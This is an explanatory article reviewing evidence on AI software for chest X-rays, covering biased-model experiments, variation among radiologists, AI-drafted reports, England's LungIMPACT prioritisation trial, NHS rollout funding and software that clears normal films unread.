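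Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia (Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

| | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
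| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Heatmaps appeared to help clinicians using the biased models, but the benefit was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mostly because clinicians accepted diagnoses of conditions patients didn't have.

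Without heatmaps, a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times as much. The software would therefore reduce overall accuracy if more than about 20% of the predictions clinicians saw were biased in this way ($2.9/(2.9+11.3)$).

The participants weren't radiologists, who might have recognised that the heatmap was in the wrong place. They also answered a survey with no patient waiting, and an editorial published with the study argued that time pressure would probably make such errors worse. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a heatmap to warn the doctor at the bedside. It is weaker evidence against auditors using heatmaps, because they know they are looking for a fault.

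### How individual radiologists respond

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings by 140 radiologists across 324 chest X-ray cases, each with software predictions for 15 findings. In the study, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with the software and 30 different ones without it. The other 33 each read 60 cases both with and without it. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far it was from the reference answer.

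Across all findings, the software's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. Without the software, their errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. The effect varied more when they judged whether a film was abnormal at all, from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. The half who benefited most improved by 0.5 points on average and the other half got worse by 0.4, so the overall average alone would have shown almost no effect.

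Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Skill did not significantly predict benefit either when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. A simpler analysis had seemed to show that weaker radiologists gained more, but this was regression to the mean. A radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better the second time, with or without software.

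The software's own accuracy mattered much more:

| Error in the software's probability | Average change in the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 worse |

Large errors were rare, with 371 readings in the last row compared with 176,130 in the first. But the effects in the later rows would be close to zero if radiologists could reliably recognise wrong predictions. For errors of the same size, overstated probabilities generally did more harm than understated ones. Yu and colleagues caution that these patterns don't show how readers used the software, which displayed probabilities but no heatmap. They suggest testing each radiologist with the software on local cases before deciding whether to provide it.

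### Reports that the software drafts

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares checking a software draft to a senior radiologist checking a trainee's work. The better drafts are now close in quality to human reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found no errors in 97.4% of the sentences drafted by a system called MAIRA-X and 97.7% of those written by radiologists. In a larger study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed something.

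At a 2026 debate covered by RSNA, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong said that the share of acceptable AI-generated reports ranged from 28% to 67% across models, and the share with invented findings from 5% to 55%. She described AI as strong when it assists a radiologist but weak when it works alone.

AI drafts clearly save time. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study, the median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For normal films it fell to 12 seconds, and radiologists finished a quarter of those in eight seconds or less. Even times this short may leave room for an independent look. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest films in 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*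 reports that they averaged 13.1 seconds on normal films without AI. Much of the time saved may therefore be typing and dictation.

In that 2023 study, software that marked findings but wrote no draft cut the average reading time by only 1.5 seconds. Reading time fell only on films where the software found nothing, to 10.8 seconds. On those same films, a radiologist has to notice anything the software missed with no prompt to help.

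The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* also describes a study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings, for example from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened outline of the middle of the chest. The developer employed the study's corresponding author. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that a 2026 crossover study by Lemke and colleagues found that AI made chest X-ray reading faster but not more accurate. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from drafts wrote slightly better reports, averaging 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those without drafts. A senior radiologist corrected every report before doctors used it, so the study doesn't show what happens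 when no one reviews the report after the person checking the draft.

Radiologists may also check less as they get used to AI-drafted reports. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who read 756 chest films with drafts and accepted a growing share of the drafts unchanged. Their growing confidence may have been justified, or they may have stopped looking as closely. Asking them wouldn't settle which, because a reader who wrongly trusted a draft wouldn't know it. The same problem applies to *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), which asked the readers in its study whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions.

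A better method is to plant errors in drafts and count how many reach the final report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) put one to three errors into half of its drafts, but it was a pilot with three readers. If radiologists catch about 80% of planted errors, researchers would need to plant about 246 errors to measure that rate to within five percentage points.

### The English lung cancer trial

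LungIMPACT tested whether software can speed up lung cancer diagnosis. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts in England. Qure.ai's qXR software processed every X-ray, and the person reading it could always see the software's marks. On randomly chosen days, qXR also moved suspicious X-rays up the worklist.

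| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis was also similar. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial can't rule out a gain of about a week.

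The hospitals couldn't act on the faster reports. England's guidelines call for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day, but only 172 patients had a same-day scan. Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the delay comes from everything after the report, such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. In an earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately, without AI, and patients with suspicious X-rays went straight to CT. The trial halved the time to diagnosis, but it included only 49 cancers.

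LungIMPACT also compared the software's results with the reports for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. Here "abnormal" means that the software or the reader recorded any finding, not necessarily the cancer.

| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| Software abnormal | 450 patients, diagnosed after 38 days | 53 patients, 106 days |
| Software normal | 22 patients, 50 days | 33 patients, 177 days |

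Readers recorded an abnormality for 89% of the patients whose film the software had flagged, but for only 40% of those it had cleared. Automation bias would produce this gap, but we would also expect it without any bias, since a tumour that the software misses is probably hard for people to see too. Separating the two explanations would require a group of readers working without the software, which the trial didn't have.

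The opposite concern is that readers overruled a correct warning for the 53 patients in the top right. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite reader errors, and some flags may have been for something other than the cancer. Overruling the software was usually reasonable. Experts reviewed 26,505 films on which the software and the report disagreed about at least one finding, and 81% needed no action. With that many false alarms, readers may start to dismiss correct flags too.

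Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine films in several countries identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one in every 2,400 films. There was no comparison group, so the count alone doesn't show how many of these cancers doctors would have found anyway. It also doesn't show whether finding them earlier helped the patients.

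### England buys the software anyway

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what technologies to use, reviewed chest X-ray software before the LungIMPACT study's results came out. Woznitza and colleagues write that NICE found too little evidence to recommend any product, partly because frequent false alarms could reduce readers' attention or trust. NICE named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions.

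In June 2026, about three months after the trial's results appeared, the government announced £20 million to put such software in every English trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* cites early data in which radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases. The comparison isn't fair, because the first figure is an average and the second is for the most complex cases. Quinn's *AI rollout in NHS to increase* reports that the data come from 25 trusts. They measure speed, not missed cancers or false alarms.

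The trial undermines the case for buying the software for speed, because saving 13 hours on the report made no detectable difference to when patients were diagnosed. But it tested only whether reordering the worklist helps, and the government also wants the software as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, so the trial doesn't show that buying it is wrong. No randomised trial has yet shown that using the software this way reduces missed lung cancers in England.

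### Normal films that nobody reads

Some software reports normal films without a radiologist reading them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues a report when it rates a film as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. But a model can also give a high-confidence normal rating to a film that shows a disease the model was never trained on.

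Plesner's Danish team, which had tested the four commercial products described earlier, studied this use in 2024. They adapted a commercial product to score how likely each film was to be abnormal and ran it on films from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists had judged 1,231 of the films abnormal and 730 normal. The last two columns follow from the team's figures:

| Sensitivity for abnormal films | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Share of all films cleared |
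|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

The software cleared 41 more normal films in the third row than in the second, but it also missed about 12 more abnormal ones, which looks like a bad trade. It still missed fewer abnormal films in every row than the radiologists, whose original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%.

The software's mistakes were more serious, however. When the researchers set its sensitivity to match that of the reports, it missed critical findings on 2.2% of the abnormal films, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Once its sensitivity reached 95.4%, it missed critical findings no more often than the reports did. The study was retrospective. Its patients were mostly old and ill, so a clinic with healthier patients could clear a larger share of its films.

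The best argument for automatic reporting is that many hospitals don't have enough radiologists. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* cites rising workloads, a shortage of physicians and tight healthcare budgets. Suppose a department with the Danish films can read only 1,700 of the 1,961 on time. If it leaves a random 261 unread, about 164 of those will be abnormal. If software set to 99% sensitivity clears 356 films, radiologists can read all the others on time, and about 12 abnormal films go unread. The advantage could be larger where some films are never read. A department that can read every film on time saves only radiologists' time, and has to weigh that against leaving the 12 abnormal films unread.

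Hong pointed out at the RSNA debate that there is no legal framework for deciding who is responsible for a finding that AI misses. A hospital can at least measure the problem by having a radiologist read a random sample of the cleared films. If a sample of 300 contains no abnormal films, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cleared films are abnormal. At the rate in the table's second row, a sample of that size would contain about ten abnormal films.
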